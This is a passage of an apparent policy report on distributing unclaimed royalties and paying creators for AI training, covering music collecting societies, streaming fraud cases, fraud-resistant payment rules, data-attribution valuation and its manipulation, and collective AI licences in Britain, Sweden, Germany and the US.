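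The original agreement let the registry use unclaimed income for its own running costs after five years and share much of the rest among owners who had registered. The people in charge of finding owners would therefore have gained from not finding them. After the US Justice Department objected to this conflict in 2009, the parties revised the agreement so that an independent representative would look after unclaimed books. The registry could spend up to a quarter of the unclaimed money on searches after five years, and the remainder could go to literacy charities after ten.

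Judge Denny Chin rejected the revised deal in March 2011, mainly because it went far beyond settling a dispute over past scanning and gave Google rights to sell whole books in the future without their owners' permission. He also thought the parties had little incentive to look for missing owners. Although the new rule had fixed the registry's conflict of interest, Google still had one because it could go on selling the books of anyone who didn't come forward.

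Alsup compared the two deals when he reviewed the Anthropic settlement. The settlement pays about ten times the Google deal's maximum per book, and it releases only claims over past conduct, so Anthropic gains no future rights in a missing author's book. A licence covering future AI training on the works of silent owners would raise Chin's objection again.

### Unmatched royalties at the Mechanical Licensing Collective

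American music has a longer record of unclaimed money. Streaming services owe a song's owners a royalty, separate from the payment for the recording, and for years they often didn't know who the owners were. The Music Modernization Act of 2018 created a licence covering all songs, and the Copyright Office chose the Mechanical Licensing Collective (MLC) to run it. Services that wanted the law's protection from lawsuits over past use had to hand over the royalties they hadn't matched to an owner.

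In 2021, 20 services transferred more than $424 million in unmatched streaming royalties to The MLC, according to Billboard's *MLC Receives Over $424M Unmatched Black Box Streaming Royalties*. After applying the final royalty rates, the collective now puts the total at about $397 million from 21 services. By May 2026 it had paid out nearly $236 million, or 59%, according to The MLC's *May 2026 Historical Royalties Update* (2026). It had paid over 97% of the royalties from 2008 to 2012, but about 56% of those from 2013 to 2017. The May payment added $1.9 million. At that pace, paying out the remaining $161 million would take another seven years.

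Matching royalties to a song often isn't enough to get all the money to its owners. In early 2026, The MLC's *Looking One Year Ahead Market Share Distributions* put the old royalties matched to registered songs at $317 million, but owners had received only $229 million. Most of the difference probably belongs to co-writers who haven't claimed their shares of songs that someone else registered.

The collective also holds newer royalties, collected since the licence began in 2021. The MLC's *2025 Annual Royalty Recap* breaks down the $614.9 million the collective held in February 2026 by the reason payment was delayed.

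| Reason | Amount | Share of royalties processed |
|---|---|---|
| No match between the recording and a registered song | $328.2 million | 7.8% |
| Matched song, but some shares unclaimed | $260.5 million | 6.2% |
| Disputes, overclaims, legal holds and reviews | $26.2 million | 0.6% |

Missing owners thus delay 22 times as much money as disputes, overclaims and all other holds combined. Fraud may be undercounted, because an undetected overclaim looks like a normal payment. Even so, a creator scheme modelled on the MLC would probably spend more effort finding people than settling disputes.

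The MLC has paid out an extra $205 million for its 2021 to 2024 distributions by rechecking old royalties as members registered more songs. But more than 95% of the recordings it still can't match have earned under $1 each, with an average of 5 or 6 cents. Searching for their owners costs more than the owners are owed. The remaining recordings must hold nearly all the unmatched money, because the low-earning ones would account for half of it only if there were about 3 billion of them. So the MLC can ignore most of the unmatched recordings and still look for the owners of most of the money.

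### Dividing the remainder by market share

The law requires the MLC to eventually give unclaimed money to the owners it has found, in proportion to their market share. These payments will start in April 2027 with royalties from January 2021, according to The MLC's *Market Share Distributions*. Each song that earned money on a service that month will receive a matching share of that month's unclaimed money, with interest. If a publisher's songs earned 20% of the royalties, the publisher will receive 20% of the unclaimed money.

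Publishers hold ten of the 14 voting seats on the MLC's board, and songwriters hold the other four. Songwriter groups writing on The Trichordist, a blog about artists' rights, argue that publishers on the board therefore profit when the collective fails to find the real owners. A law journal article, *How To Get Rich Without Even Trying* (2023), proposes equal representation and a fund that uses unclaimed money to support songwriters.

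The MLC has some safeguards. Music services pay its running costs, so publishers don't save money by cutting the search. The services have spent a quarter of a billion dollars on setting up and running the collective, according to DIMA's *U.S. Copyright Office's Redesignation of the MLC and DLC* (2026), a statement from their trade association. Five songwriters and five representatives of song owners sit on a committee that oversees unclaimed royalties, and members can search the list of unmatched recordings. But although publishers don't pay the search cost *c*, they still lose *q* × *v* whenever the MLC finds someone who is owed money.

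So far, the MLC hasn't rushed to divide the unclaimed money. The law allows it to after three years, but the Copyright Office advised waiting at least five, according to Billboard's *Copyright Office Recommends MLC's Distribution of Pre-2021 Unmatched Royalties Not Occur* (2021), and the MLC plans to wait about six. Its match rate for 2021 has reached 94%. This is decent evidence that the board isn't grabbing the money, but it can't show how many owners a more motivated searcher would have found in that time.

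In The Trichordist's *Artist Rights Institute and Abby North Press Copyright Office for Accountability* (2025), critics argue that Congress meant the interest on unmatched royalties to punish services for paying late, and that the MLC has no authority for its investment policy. They want the MLC to publish its investment holdings every month and to publish the match rates of the companies that do its matching. The MLC says it will add interest at the legal rate when it distributes royalties that remain unmatched, so the critics' concern applies mainly to who keeps any return above that rate and who covers a loss.

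### Choosing a rule

The options differ in who gains when an owner stays missing.

| Rule for unclaimed money | Example | Who gains if the search fails |
|---|---|---|
| Defendant keeps it | Per-claim settlements | The defendant |
| Equal shares for claimed works | Anthropic settlement | Owners with many claimed works |
| Market share | MLC, from 2027 | Owners of the most popular songs |
| Operator's running costs | First Google Books agreement | The operator and those who fund it |
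| Charity | Revised Google Books agreement | The charity and whoever chooses it |
| Held for late owners | MLC, before 2027 | Nobody, unless the operator keeps the income |

Dividing unclaimed money by market share is probably the worst match for missing creators, because it gives obscure writers' money to famous ones, but market share is simple to calculate. Equal shares would reward anyone who registered thousands of worthless works if the scheme paid per song or per photograph.

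Holding unclaimed money for its owners is the fairest rule at first, but it can't continue forever because records get worse with age and owners die. A scheme could hold the money for five or six years, spend a fixed part of it on searching for owners, then divide the rest, keeping a small reserve for owners who come forward late. Someone who would receive none of the divided money should decide when to stop searching.

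### Rules for operators, and whether they follow them

A 2014 European Union directive sets rules for collecting societies. They must keep creators' money apart from their own, deduct no more than their justified and documented management costs, and publish a yearly report with audited figures. They should normally pay members within nine months of the end of the year in which they collected the money. If they can't find the owner of a work, they must identify the work to members first and later to the public.

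After three years, a society may treat the remaining money as impossible to distribute, and its members' general assembly decides how to use it. Owners can still claim their share, and governments may limit the uses, for example to cultural or social funds for creators. But the members who vote are those the society has already found, so the directive leaves much of the conflict unresolved.

Compliance has varied. In 2018, Spain's culture ministry formally warned SGAE, the country's main society for songwriters and composers, for failing to meet its legal obligations. The next year, the international confederation of such societies expelled SGAE for 12 months. The ministry had the power to step in, but used it only after members had complained for years, partly about how SGAE counted the use of their music.

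The U.S. Copyright Office, which reviews the MLC periodically, renewed the MLC's role in June 2026 after receiving more than 60 comments, most of which strongly supported the current bodies (U.S. Copyright Office, 2026). It also recommended more disclosure of match rates and investments, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US Register of Copyrights continues The MLC's designation*. The renewal doesn't depend on the MLC following these recommendations, and the next review won't begin until January 2029.

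An operator's self-reported match rate is weak evidence of how hard it looks for owners, because an easy catalogue produces a high rate with little work. An outside auditor could test this directly by drawing 200 random works with more than, say, $100 unclaimed and spending an hour looking for each owner. If the auditor found 60 of them, a modest search could reach about 30% of the owners the operator had missed in that group, and the operator should keep looking before it divides the money.

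## What the payment is tied to: works, uses or influence on the model

Once an operator has found the owners, it has to decide how much to pay each of them. It can pay for each work, for each use of a work, or for the effect a work had on the model, and cheats will fake whichever of these it pays for.

### Payment per work

Equal payment per work was a fairly safe rule for the Anthropic settlement, because its list of works was closed and books that share a registration count as one work. The rule is much riskier for a yearly licence that admits new works.

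Suppose a fund divides $1 million a year equally among registered pictures, and 10,000 photographers have each registered 100. Each picture earns $1. A photographer who cuts every picture into ten pieces and registers each piece separately now has 1,000 works and receives almost $1,000 instead of $100. If someone instead generates a million pictures with AI and registers them, that person takes half the fund and reduces every honest photographer's payment to $50. This is profitable as long as a picture costs less than 50 cents to make and register.

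Some works have been that cheap for years. In 2019, an AI music company agreed to supply Michael Smith, a North Carolina musician, with 1,000 to 10,000 songs a month. He would pay $2,000 a month or 15% of the songs' streaming income, whichever was greater, according to the US Department of Justice's indictment in his later fraud case, *United States of America v. Michael Smith*. At the minimum payment, 10,000 songs would cost 20 cents each.

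By October 2026, the streaming service Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new tracks on peak days. These tracks made up only 1% to 3% of plays, and Deezer found that up to 85% of those plays in 2025 were fraudulent, according to a company announcement, *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). If Deezer paid equally for each new track, AI-generated tracks would receive about half the money on a peak day. Payment per play gives them at most 3%, and possibly less than 0.5% once Deezer excludes the fraudulent plays, on which it pays no royalties. Deezer sells its detection software, so it has a reason to stress the problem, but the gap would remain even if its figures were far off.

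An operator that wants to keep paying per work can try to reject mass-produced works, but people are bad at spotting them. Deezer commissioned a survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, and 97% could not tell two AI-generated songs from a real one. Deezer's software recognises music from the most widely used generators, and the company says it has made progress in detecting music from generators it has no examples of.

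The operator can also require evidence that someone wanted the work. In July 2026, Deezer announced that it would remove tracks linked to fraud or unplayed for months (Belfiore, 2026, *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour*). A training fund has no plays to count, but it could require a sale, a library copy or the developer's own record that it trained on the work. The developer's record is probably the best of these, since a developer has little reason to train on a million junk pictures, but it depends on the developer being honest about what it used.

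A registration fee stops mass production only if it exceeds the expected payment, and then honest photographers gain nothing from registering either. A better scheme would pay in full for each person's first 100 works and very little for the rest. A cheat would then need thousands of names, so the limit works only if identity checks keep out made-up claimants. An agency that files for many photographers would need a separate limit for each of them.

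### Payment per use

Most music services pay rightsholders by use, dividing a share of each month's revenue in proportion to plays. If 1,000 subscribers pay $10 each and make 100,000 plays in total, and the service keeps nothing, each play earns 10 cents.

A cheat now uploads some tracks, spends $100 on ten accounts and programs them to make 50,000 plays. The pool grows to $10,100 and total plays to 150,000. The cheat has a third of the plays and receives about $3,367, a profit of $3,267. The honest creators' income falls from $10,000 to $6,733, although their listeners' behavior has not changed.

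The cheat profits because each fake account plays 5,000 tracks, while real accounts average 100. If the service pays out all its revenue, an extra account in a large pool pays for itself once it makes more plays than the average subscriber. If the service pays out only a fraction *α*, the account has to make 1/*α* times the average. With an average of 100 plays a month and a payout of 70%, the threshold is about 143 plays a month, or fewer than five a day.

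### How Michael Smith faked billions of plays

Smith ran this fraud from 2017 to 2024. He pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud in March 2026, and in October a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison, according to the US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026). Prosecutors had wanted nearly four years. Smith agreed to return $8 million, according to Cooke's *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* (2026). The indictment had alleged more than $10 million.

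In October 2017, Smith emailed himself an estimate of his earnings. He had 1,040 accounts, each of which could play about 636 songs a day. At half a cent a play, that came to $3,307 a day, or about $1.2 million a year. Each account would earn about $95 a month, far more than a subscription cost. He cut that cost by buying family plans, which are cheaper per person.

To avoid detection, Smith had to spread the plays across many songs. Streaming services would notice a billion plays of one song, but not a few thousand plays of each of several hundred thousand songs. He told his partners in 2018 that they needed "a TON of content with small amounts of Streams". His own catalogue was too small, so he turned to the AI music company, whose chief executive described the product as "instant music". Smith gave the files random names, including the artist names "Calm Baseball" and "Calorie Event".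 In February 2024, he wrote that the music had earned $12 million from more than 4 billion plays, or about 0.3 cents a play.

Payment per use therefore still rewards mass-producing works. If an operator looks for suspicious numbers of plays on each work, a cheat with more works can hide more plays. The operator should also check the accounts that make the plays and the people who collect the money. Smith used separate internet connections and debit cards in false names to make his accounts look unrelated.

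The services and distributors had warnings. One distributor told Smith in 2018 that several services had reported abuse, and he replied that there was "absolutely no fraud going on whatsoever". The MLC says it identified the fraud early and kept its royalties from being diverted, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Streaming fraud man who pocketed $8m*.

Smith's lawyers argued that he had not really affected any artists or songwriters. Prosecutors disputed this, and the way services divide revenue supports them, because money paid for fake plays comes out of everyone else's share. But each artist lost so little that none had much reason to look for the loss.

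### Music for an audience that was asleep

In Spain, the collecting society SGAE paid for real broadcasts but gave too little weight to audience size. Music broadcast at night received 70% of the society's television royalties with 1% of the audience, according to El Plural's *18 detenido en la 'Operación Rueda' contra la SGAE*. It therefore earned more than 200 times as much per viewer as music at other hours.

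Police investigated an arrangement known as *la rueda*, "the wheel", and detained 18 people. Some members allegedly registered lightly reworked public-domain pieces as new compositions, and television executives had them broadcast late at night. The broadcasters were often listed as the music's publishers, and some executives allegedly received writing credits, so both sides could share the royalties, according to CMU, a music business news service.

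In 2020, a Spanish court began investigating the role of 14 television channels, including the public broadcaster, in a possible fraud of €100 million between 2006 and 2011 (Del Valle 2020, *Spain*). The fraud is alleged, but the way the money was divided shows that the rule was open to abuse whether or not anyone broke the law. SGAE approved a reform in February 2015. Weighting each broadcast by its audience removes most of the incentive for abuse, because a song that nobody hears earns almost nothing.

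An AI scheme would face the same choice of what to count as a use. If a developer paid each time its chatbot retrieved an article to answer a question, a publisher could have bots ask about its articles all day. Counting the paying customers who received the article would be safer, though a cheat can buy paid accounts too.

### Fraud-proof division

*Fraud-Proof Revenue Division on Subscription Platforms* (Ghosh, Neoh and colleagues, 2025) looks for payment rules that make fake plays unprofitable even if nobody detects them. It calls a rule fraud-proof if adding fake accounts, whatever their listening pattern, can never raise the combined payment of any group of artists by more than the accounts' subscription fees.

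They also call a rule bribery-proof if changing what existing subscribers play can never earn a group of artists more than those subscribers' fees. This covers artists who pay for someone's subscription in return for control over what the account plays. They call a rule Sybil-proof if artists can't gain by splitting into several identities or merging, as long as each subscriber's total listening to them stays the same.

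Dividing one pool by plays fails the tests for fraud and bribery, as the $3,367 example shows. The alternative is to divide each subscriber's fee only among the artists that subscriber played. The cheat's ten accounts can then return at most the $100 they cost. If the service keeps 30%, they return $70 and the cheat loses $30. Honest creators still receive everything due from their own listeners.

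Ghosh and colleagues prove that every rule that handles each subscriber's fee separately is fraud-proof and bribery-proof. Such rules aren't necessarily Sybil-proof. For example, a service might split each subscriber's fee equally among the artists they played, however often they played each one. If a subscriber played three artists, one of them could raise their share from a third to three fifths by splitting into three names that each get some plays.

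| Payment rule | Fake accounts | Bribed subscribers | Splitting into several artists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool divided by plays | Can profit | Can profit | No gain |
| Each fee divided by that subscriber's plays | No profit | No profit | No gain |
| Each fee divided equally among artists played | No profit | No profit | Can gain |

They also show that catching cheats is hard under pooled division. An investigator would look for a small group of artists whose income from some set of accounts far exceeds what those accounts paid. This problem is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly. The result concerns the worst case, so investigators may still catch some cheats, as they caught Smith, but an operator shouldn't expect software to find every well-hidden fraud.

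The drawback of dividing each subscriber's fee separately is that plays no longer earn the same amount. A subscriber who plays one song in a month gives that artist the whole payment, while one who plays 1,000 songs gives a thousandth of it for each. Ghosh and colleagues prove that some inequality of this kind is unavoidable, because any rule that limits the best-paid artist's income per play to a fixed multiple of the worst-paid artist's is open to both fraud and bribery.

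One proposal reduces the inequality by taking more of the service's commission from people who listen less. Suppose two subscribers pay $10 each, and the service passes on 70% of the total, or $14. One subscriber plays 20 songs and the other plays 180.

| Rule | Light listener's play | Heavy listener's play |
|---|---|---|
| Pool divided by plays | 7.0 cents | 7.0 cents |
| Each fee divided separately | 35.0 cents | 3.9 cents |
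| More commission from light listeners | 20.0 cents | 5.6 cents |

Under the new rule, $4 of the light listener's fee and all $10 of the heavy listener's fee go to artists. The rule passes the same three tests as dividing each subscriber's fee according to their plays. But a cheat with a heavily used account now breaks even instead of losing 30% of the fee, and each such account takes about $3 from the other artists.

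The researchers compared the three fraud-proof rules on the listening histories of about 583,000 people, covering 439,000 artists and 27 billion plays. Their proposal kept income per play closest to equal, especially when the service took a larger commission. Splitting each subscriber's payment equally among the artists they had played made income per play the least equal.

The protection depends on every account costing its full fee. A cheat who takes over real subscribers' accounts pays nothing and can still collect the artists' share of each fee. The paper leaves services with free, advertising-funded accounts to future work and doesn't try to decide whether AI-generated songs with real listeners should earn royalties. Even so, dividing each fee separately would have kept Smith's earnings below what he spent on accounts, whichever songs he used.

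### Payment by influence

Counting uses is a poor way to measure what a developer gains from training on a work, because the developer may train on a book once and benefit from it in millions of answers. Researchers have therefore proposed paying owners according to data attribution, which estimates how much a training item affected a model's behaviour.

The obvious way to measure a work's influence on a model is to remove the work, retrain the model and see how much worse it performs. This fails when works overlap. *A Marketplace for Data* (2018) points out that if two sellers offer identical data, the model performs no worse without either one's copy, so neither seller is paid.

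The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, avoids this problem in four steps:

1. Choose a measure of the model's value, such as its accuracy on a test or the income it earns.
2. Put the works in some order and add them one at a time.
3. Record how much the value rises when each work joins.
4. Repeat this for every possible order and pay each work its average rise.

For a work *i*, with *V* as the measure of value, the payment is the average of

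*V*(earlier works and *i*) − *V*(earlier works).

The Shapley value is the only method that meets four conditions: the payments add up to the total value, works that contribute equally receive equal payments, a work that adds nothing receives nothing, and a work's payments for two tasks add up to its payment for both together.

### The copying attack

Suppose a model earns $1,200 whether it is trained on work A, work B or both, because the two are interchangeable. Whichever work is added first adds $1,200 and the other adds nothing, so averaging over the two possible orders gives each owner $600.

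Now A's owner submits a copy of A. The three works are interchangeable, so each comes first in a third of the orders and earns $400. A's owner receives $800, two thirds of the money, and B's owner receives $400, although the model is no better than before. With *m* versions of one work against a single rival, the copier's share is *m*/(*m* + 1), so the copier would receive 90% with nine versions.

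An early experiment in *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) confirmed the effect. One party supplied images of the handwritten digits 0 and 8, and another supplied 2 and 8. The second party then entered the same data under up to four more identities. When payments depended on accuracy, the copier's combined payment rose with each copy and the honest party's fell. With a redesigned measure of value, the two received equal amounts however many copies there were. The test used a very simple model and three digits, so it confirms the arithmetic but provides little evidence about books and language models.

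Other proposals change how a work's contribution is averaged across groups of works. A copy adds value only to groups that don't already include the original, and small groups are more likely to lack it. *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) therefore recommends giving small groups less weight. One method that does this is the Banzhaf value, which averages a work's contribution over all possible groups of other works, giving each group equal weight.

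| Extra copies of A | Shapley: A's owner | Shapley: B's owner | Banzhaf: A's owner | Banzhaf: B's owner | Banzhaf: left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $600 | $600 | $600 | $600 | $0 |
| One | $800 | $400 | $600 | $300 | $300 |
| Two | $900 | $300 | $450 | $150 | $600 |

Under the Banzhaf value, copying a work no longer raises the copier's total payment, and a second copy lowers it. A spiteful competitor could still make a single copy, since that halves the rival's payment without reducing the competitor's own. The operator also has to be careful with the leftover $300, because dividing it among the three works in proportion to their payments would give A's owner $800 again.

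Cheats can also divide their data among shell companies. If a scheme treats each company as one participant, an owner with two works and a rival with one each get half the money when all three works are interchangeable. The first owner can raise that share to two thirds by moving one work to a second company. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025) solves this by making a company's payment independent of how others group their data. It leaves copying unsolved, and notes that a fix for one attack can leave a scheme open to people who only copy other owners' valuable data.

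*Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (2026) proposes grouping similar content before valuing it, so that copies count as one contribution. It also warns that paying by the volume of distinct data resists exact copies but not works that an owner has split or paraphrased. Paraphrases are the more serious threat to a creator payment scheme now that language models can rewrite a book cheaply.

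If the method groups works too loosely, two honest reporters who covered the same event may share one payment, but if it groups too strictly, a reworded copy counts as new. The operator must also divide each group's payment among its members, and equal shares per item would let cheats gain from copying again. Dated ownership records could help the operator identify the original, but only if cheats can't fill the catalogue with their own entries.

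### Altering a work to look influential

An owner can also cheat without making copies, by slightly altering their data before submitting it. *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (2024) tested two such attacks. In the Shadow Attack, the owner trains stand-in models on similar data to work out which changes would raise the payment. In the Outlier Attack, the owner only needs to query the real model, and alters the data until the model treats it as unusual, because attribution methods tend to give unusual items more credit.

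The Shadow Attack raised the cheat's payment to between 200% and 456% of the honest amount, and the Outlier Attack raised it to between 185% and 643%. An owner due $100 could receive up to $643 with changes that a person wouldn't notice.

An operator can partly prevent this for published books by getting the text from a library or the developer's own files instead of accepting the owner's upload. Someone who writes new works for the scheme could still include the unusual features from the start.

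### How a developer can reduce what it owes

Developers control the model, so they can manipulate attribution too. Keating, Torp and colleagues (2026), in *FU-AUTHOR*, tested this on the attribution methods TRAK and LoGra. Both use gradients, which show how a model's internal numbers would change if it learned from a passage. To find the sources of a generated sentence, the methods look for training passages with similar gradients.

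The researchers trained NanoGPT, a small language model, on the 20 most popular copyright-free books from Project Gutenberg. They treated 15 as works whose authors were owed money and five as free to use, and repeated the test with five different divisions of the books. At each of 1,000 points in the generated text, the attribution method picked the 1,000 most influential passages, and the payment was split equally among them. The developer kept any money assigned to the free books.

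The developer then trained the model further on the payable books. In stronger versions, it also used unlearning to make the model worse on the free books. The table shows the authors' share of each dollar and how often the model correctly predicted the next token (a word or part of one) in unseen passages from the payable books.

| Extra training | Authors' share, TRAK | Authors' share, LoGra | Correct predictions |
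|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72 cents | 72 cents | 68.1% |
| More training on payable books | 65 cents | 67 cents | 60.5% |
| Plus mild unlearning of free books | 47 cents | 61 cents | 58.0% |
| Plus stronger unlearning | 26 cents | 60 cents | 48.4% |

The authors' share fell by 62.5% under TRAK and 16.7% under LoGra, probably because a passage the model has already learned well produces a small gradient and so receives less credit. Unlearning has the opposite effect on the free books, raising their credit. The developer needed no access to the attribution method and could defend each kind of extra training as ordinary improvement.

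The strongest attack cut the model's share of correct predictions by almost 20 percentage points, a loss that few companies would accept in a product. Keating and colleagues reply that the model still wrote in the authors' style. An AI judge identified the source book from the generated text 82% of the time after the attack, compared with 67% before. But a customer who wants a good writing assistant would probably care about more than a recognisable style. The experiment shows that pay can move in the wrong direction, but it is weaker evidence that a company would save 62.5% on a model it could sell.

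A contract could remove most of this incentive. The developer saves money only because each dollar is divided among free and payable books alike. If the contract fixed the authors' total at, say, 5% of revenue, and used attribution only to divide that sum, moving credit to Shakespeare would save the developer nothing. The developer could still move credit between authors, perhaps towards a publisher it owned. In a separate test that targeted only the *Star Wars* screenplay, George Lucas's share for a passage about Luke and the Death Star fell from 45 cents of each dollar to 10 cents.

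Because this kind of payment depends on generated text, owners could also fake uses of their work. A novelist could set up accounts to request thousands of stories that resemble their own book. Dividing each customer's fee separately, instead of pooling all the fees, would limit the profit from this, as it does for music.

### What attribution can do for large models

An exact Shapley calculation is infeasible for a large scheme because the operator would have to train a model on every possible combination of works. Twenty books have about a million combinations. For the 449,731 books claimed in the Anthropic settlement, the number of combinations has more than 135,000 digits.

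Gradient methods avoid the retraining, and researchers have applied them to language models with billions of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. They can suggest which passages are most closely connected to an output, which is useful for research and perhaps for showing an owner that a model drew on their work. Dividing money requires much more, because the amounts must be accurate for each work and stay accurate when people try to manipulate them. The experiments above used small models and small collections, so they don't show that payments would meet either requirement for the models that companies sell.

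Checking the amounts would also be difficult. An auditor would have to retrain the model without the book in question and compare the two versions. Removing one book out of several hundred thousand would probably change a large model less than retraining it from a different random starting point. If an author was paid $40 and claimed $60, it would be very hard for either the author or the operator to prove which amount was right.

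Attribution may work better for dividing money between broad groups. Five groups, such as fiction, news, textbooks, music and photographs, have only 32 combinations, so a scheme could test them all on a smaller stand-in model, then pay equally per work within each group. An owner couldn't create a sixth group, and a copied book would hardly change fiction's total contribution.

The groups would still argue about *V*, the measure of value. A test of factual questions would favour textbooks and news, while a test of storytelling would favour fiction. One reasonable answer is to weight the tests by what paying customers use the model for, but the developer holds the usage data, so an auditor would need access to it.

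## Licences, registries and statutory funds for AI training

AI companies have so far made deals mostly with large rights holders. Serena Dederding, general counsel of Britain's Copyright Licensing Agency, told a UK Parliament committee that direct deals tend to be between the larger developers and the larger publishers and news companies. Publishers' Licensing Services' *IPG Autumn Conference 2026* (2026) reports that speakers at the event put known revenue from licensing data to AI companies at $3.2 billion since 2023. The Anthropic settlement is worth almost half as much. Collective licences, registries and statutory funds are meant to pay everyone else.

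### Britain's licence for text

The Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA) has two members, Publishers' Licensing Services (PLS) and the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society (ALCS). The CLA's *Development of CLA Generative AI Licence* scheduled the licence's launch for the third quarter of 2025, but the launch then slipped to 2026, according to *CLA's response to UK copyright and AI consultation findings*.

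Tobitt (2026) reported in *New AI licensing scheme to help smaller publishers strike deals with platforms* that PLS began inviting publishers to join the scheme in March 2026. Publishers of books, magazines, digital news and academic work can opt in and supply the works they want to include, whether or not they belong to PLS. The CLA has built an online store where AI companies would pay to train on these works or to look things up in them while answering a question. The law firm Wiggin says the revenue will go back to the publishers. More than 250 publishers have opted in, according to Books+Publishing's *More than 250 UK publishers opt in to collective AI licensing scheme*. Some magazine publishers license their work through a different body, NLA Media Access, which has its own AI plans, so a small publisher first has to find out which society to ask.

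In 2026 the scheme had more publishers offering work than AI companies buying licences. The CLA was in early talks with AI companies when PLS opened the scheme, and in the autumn PLS was still calling collective licensing "a possible route", so publishers had probably received no training fees by then.

Tobitt's account of the launch doesn't cover how PLS will check who owns the AI rights in a work, how authors and publishers will split the fees, or what an agent may charge. The ownership check matters most because a publishing contract signed in 2005 is unlikely to mention AI training, so a publisher that opts in its whole catalogue may license rights that some of its authors kept.

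Tom West, who runs PLS, gave Tobitt three reasons why large developers would buy. Publishers are blocking unlicensed scraping, which makes good text harder to get; a licence is quicker than a lawsuit; and developers need human writing because the web is filling up with poor material. The first reason is the strongest, because the store sells clean files from many small publishers that a developer would otherwise have to approach one by one.

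Legal certainty is a weaker reason to buy a licence in Britain. In a case brought by the picture agency Getty Images, a court held that Stability AI's image model stored no copies of Getty's pictures and so was not itself an infringing copy. That decision is under appeal, according to Lewis Silkin's *Copyright owners v AI developers* (2026). While it stands, a company may be able to train a model abroad and sell it in Britain without a licence. In March 2026 the government dropped its plan to permit training unless owners objected, and said it no longer had a preferred option. A House of Lords committee urged it that month to put licensing first, according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and copyright* (2026).

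### Music licences in Sweden and Germany

STIM, the Swedish society for songwriters and composers, launched a licence for AI music in September 2025. It covers only works whose creators have explicitly agreed, and it began as a pilot with a limited number of works, according to RouteNote's *STIM AI music licence*. The first licensee was Songfox, a Stockholm startup whose users make covers and AI-generated songs. Songwriters who don't join keep their rights.

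STIM divides licence money according to which works influenced each generated song, as traced by a company called Sureel. CISAC's *STIM launches world’s first collective AI music licence* says this makes revenues auditable in real time, though CISAC is the confederation of collecting societies and has an interest in the licence doing well. The Star's *Sweden launches AI music licence to protect songwriters* (2025) reports that tracking is a condition of the licence, so licensees can't decline to report what they generate. An audit trail can show where the money went, but not whether the software credited the right songs, and a developer could easily shift the results of the attribution methods tested in *FU-AUTHOR*. STIM's pilot, with few songs and one small licensee, is also a much easier setting for attribution than a commercial chatbot.

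GEMA, the German society, represents more than 100,000 music creators. One of its two products is PLAI, a dataset that bundles recordings, descriptions of them and the rights needed to train on them. GEMA sells PLAI only to makers of tools that help musicians, for example by transcribing a recording, and not to companies whose models generate music. GEMA curates the dataset with its partners, so strangers can't upload files to collect royalties. GEMA doesn't mention any customers or payments in its description.

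The other product is a licence for generative services. In *Two components*, GEMA asks for 30% of the net income that a provider earns from its model, including subscription fees, with a minimum royalty for services that earn little. It also wants to license later uses of the generated music. A song generator with €10 million of net income would owe €3 million under the 30% share alone. A company that sells only music might be able to afford that, but a general chatbot also draws on books and journalism. If the owners of each asked for 30% too, the developer would owe 90% of its net income. Any collective price for general models has to reflect how much of the service each kind of work supports.

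A Munich court gave GEMA some legal leverage in November 2025 when it ruled that OpenAI needs a GEMA licence to train on German songwriters' lyrics, according to *Open AI must pay GEMA licence fee for ChatGPT* (Klos, 2025). The slides *AI, Copyright, and the Commons* (Hollich, 2026) describe the infringement more narrowly, as storing lyrics in the model and reproducing them in its answers. Under that narrower reading, a developer could avoid needing a licence if it could stop its model from memorising songs. GEMA's report for 2025, published in March 2026, still described the ruling as a "high opportunity" for additional income, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Germany’s GEMA paid out $1.3B to rightsholders in 2025, up 1.4% YoY*.

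### A licence without the files

The Copyright Clearance Center (CCC), a US body that has run collective licences since 1978, licenses works for AI training but does not supply them. According to its *AI Systems Training License* (2026), organisations buy the licence for works they already purchase or subscribe to, and CCC passes royalties to the rightsholders. The licence covers AI systems used outside the buyer's organisation, such as a public language model on the web, and a separate CCC licence covers AI used only inside a company. According to WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, both buyers and rightsholders join voluntarily, and rightsholders remain free to sell the same rights elsewhere.

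If a rightsholder hasn't joined, the licence doesn't cover their works, and the developer must ask them directly or rely on fair use. The requirement to hold a lawful copy also reduces the threat from invented works, because a fraudster who registered a made-up journal would earn little if no AI company subscribed to it. It does not stop a publisher from collecting for a book after the rights have returned to the author.

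Another collective licence pays for the use of articles in AI answers, not for training. Yahoo became its first licensee in November 2026 (Deck, 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model*). Payments depend on how an AI product uses an article and whether it credits the publisher. Using an article to check a fact might earn less than displaying detailed election results with a credit to the Associated Press. Such use is easier to log than training, and collective licences may first earn steady money from it.

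### How an extended licence works

All four training licences above leave out creators who don't sign up. The Nordic countries dealt with the same gap in the early 1960s. Public broadcasters had contracts with the music societies but couldn't check whether each song's creator belonged to one, so they played everything. The societies promised to meet claims from non-members, but *Extended Collective Licensing for Use of Copyrighted Works for Machine Learning* (Axhamn, 2025) explains that playing those songs was still infringement and could bring criminal penalties.

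The broadcasters first asked for a compulsory licence. Owners' organisations and the committee drafting the law rejected this as too great an intrusion on authors' rights. They agreed instead on the extended collective licence, in which a user and a collecting society freely negotiate a contract and the law extends it to similar works by non-members. Non-members have a right to payment and can opt out. If the two sides don't agree on a price, there is no licence to extend.

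In the 1980s the Nordic countries applied the model to photocopying in schools, where nobody could count the copies of each work. Schools often paid a lump sum, and rough statistics from a few of them were used instead of a full count. Lawmakers required the society to treat non-members the same as members when it shared out the money, and allowed non-members to claim an individual payment if they could prove how much schools had copied their work. The law also provided for mediation when negotiations stalled.

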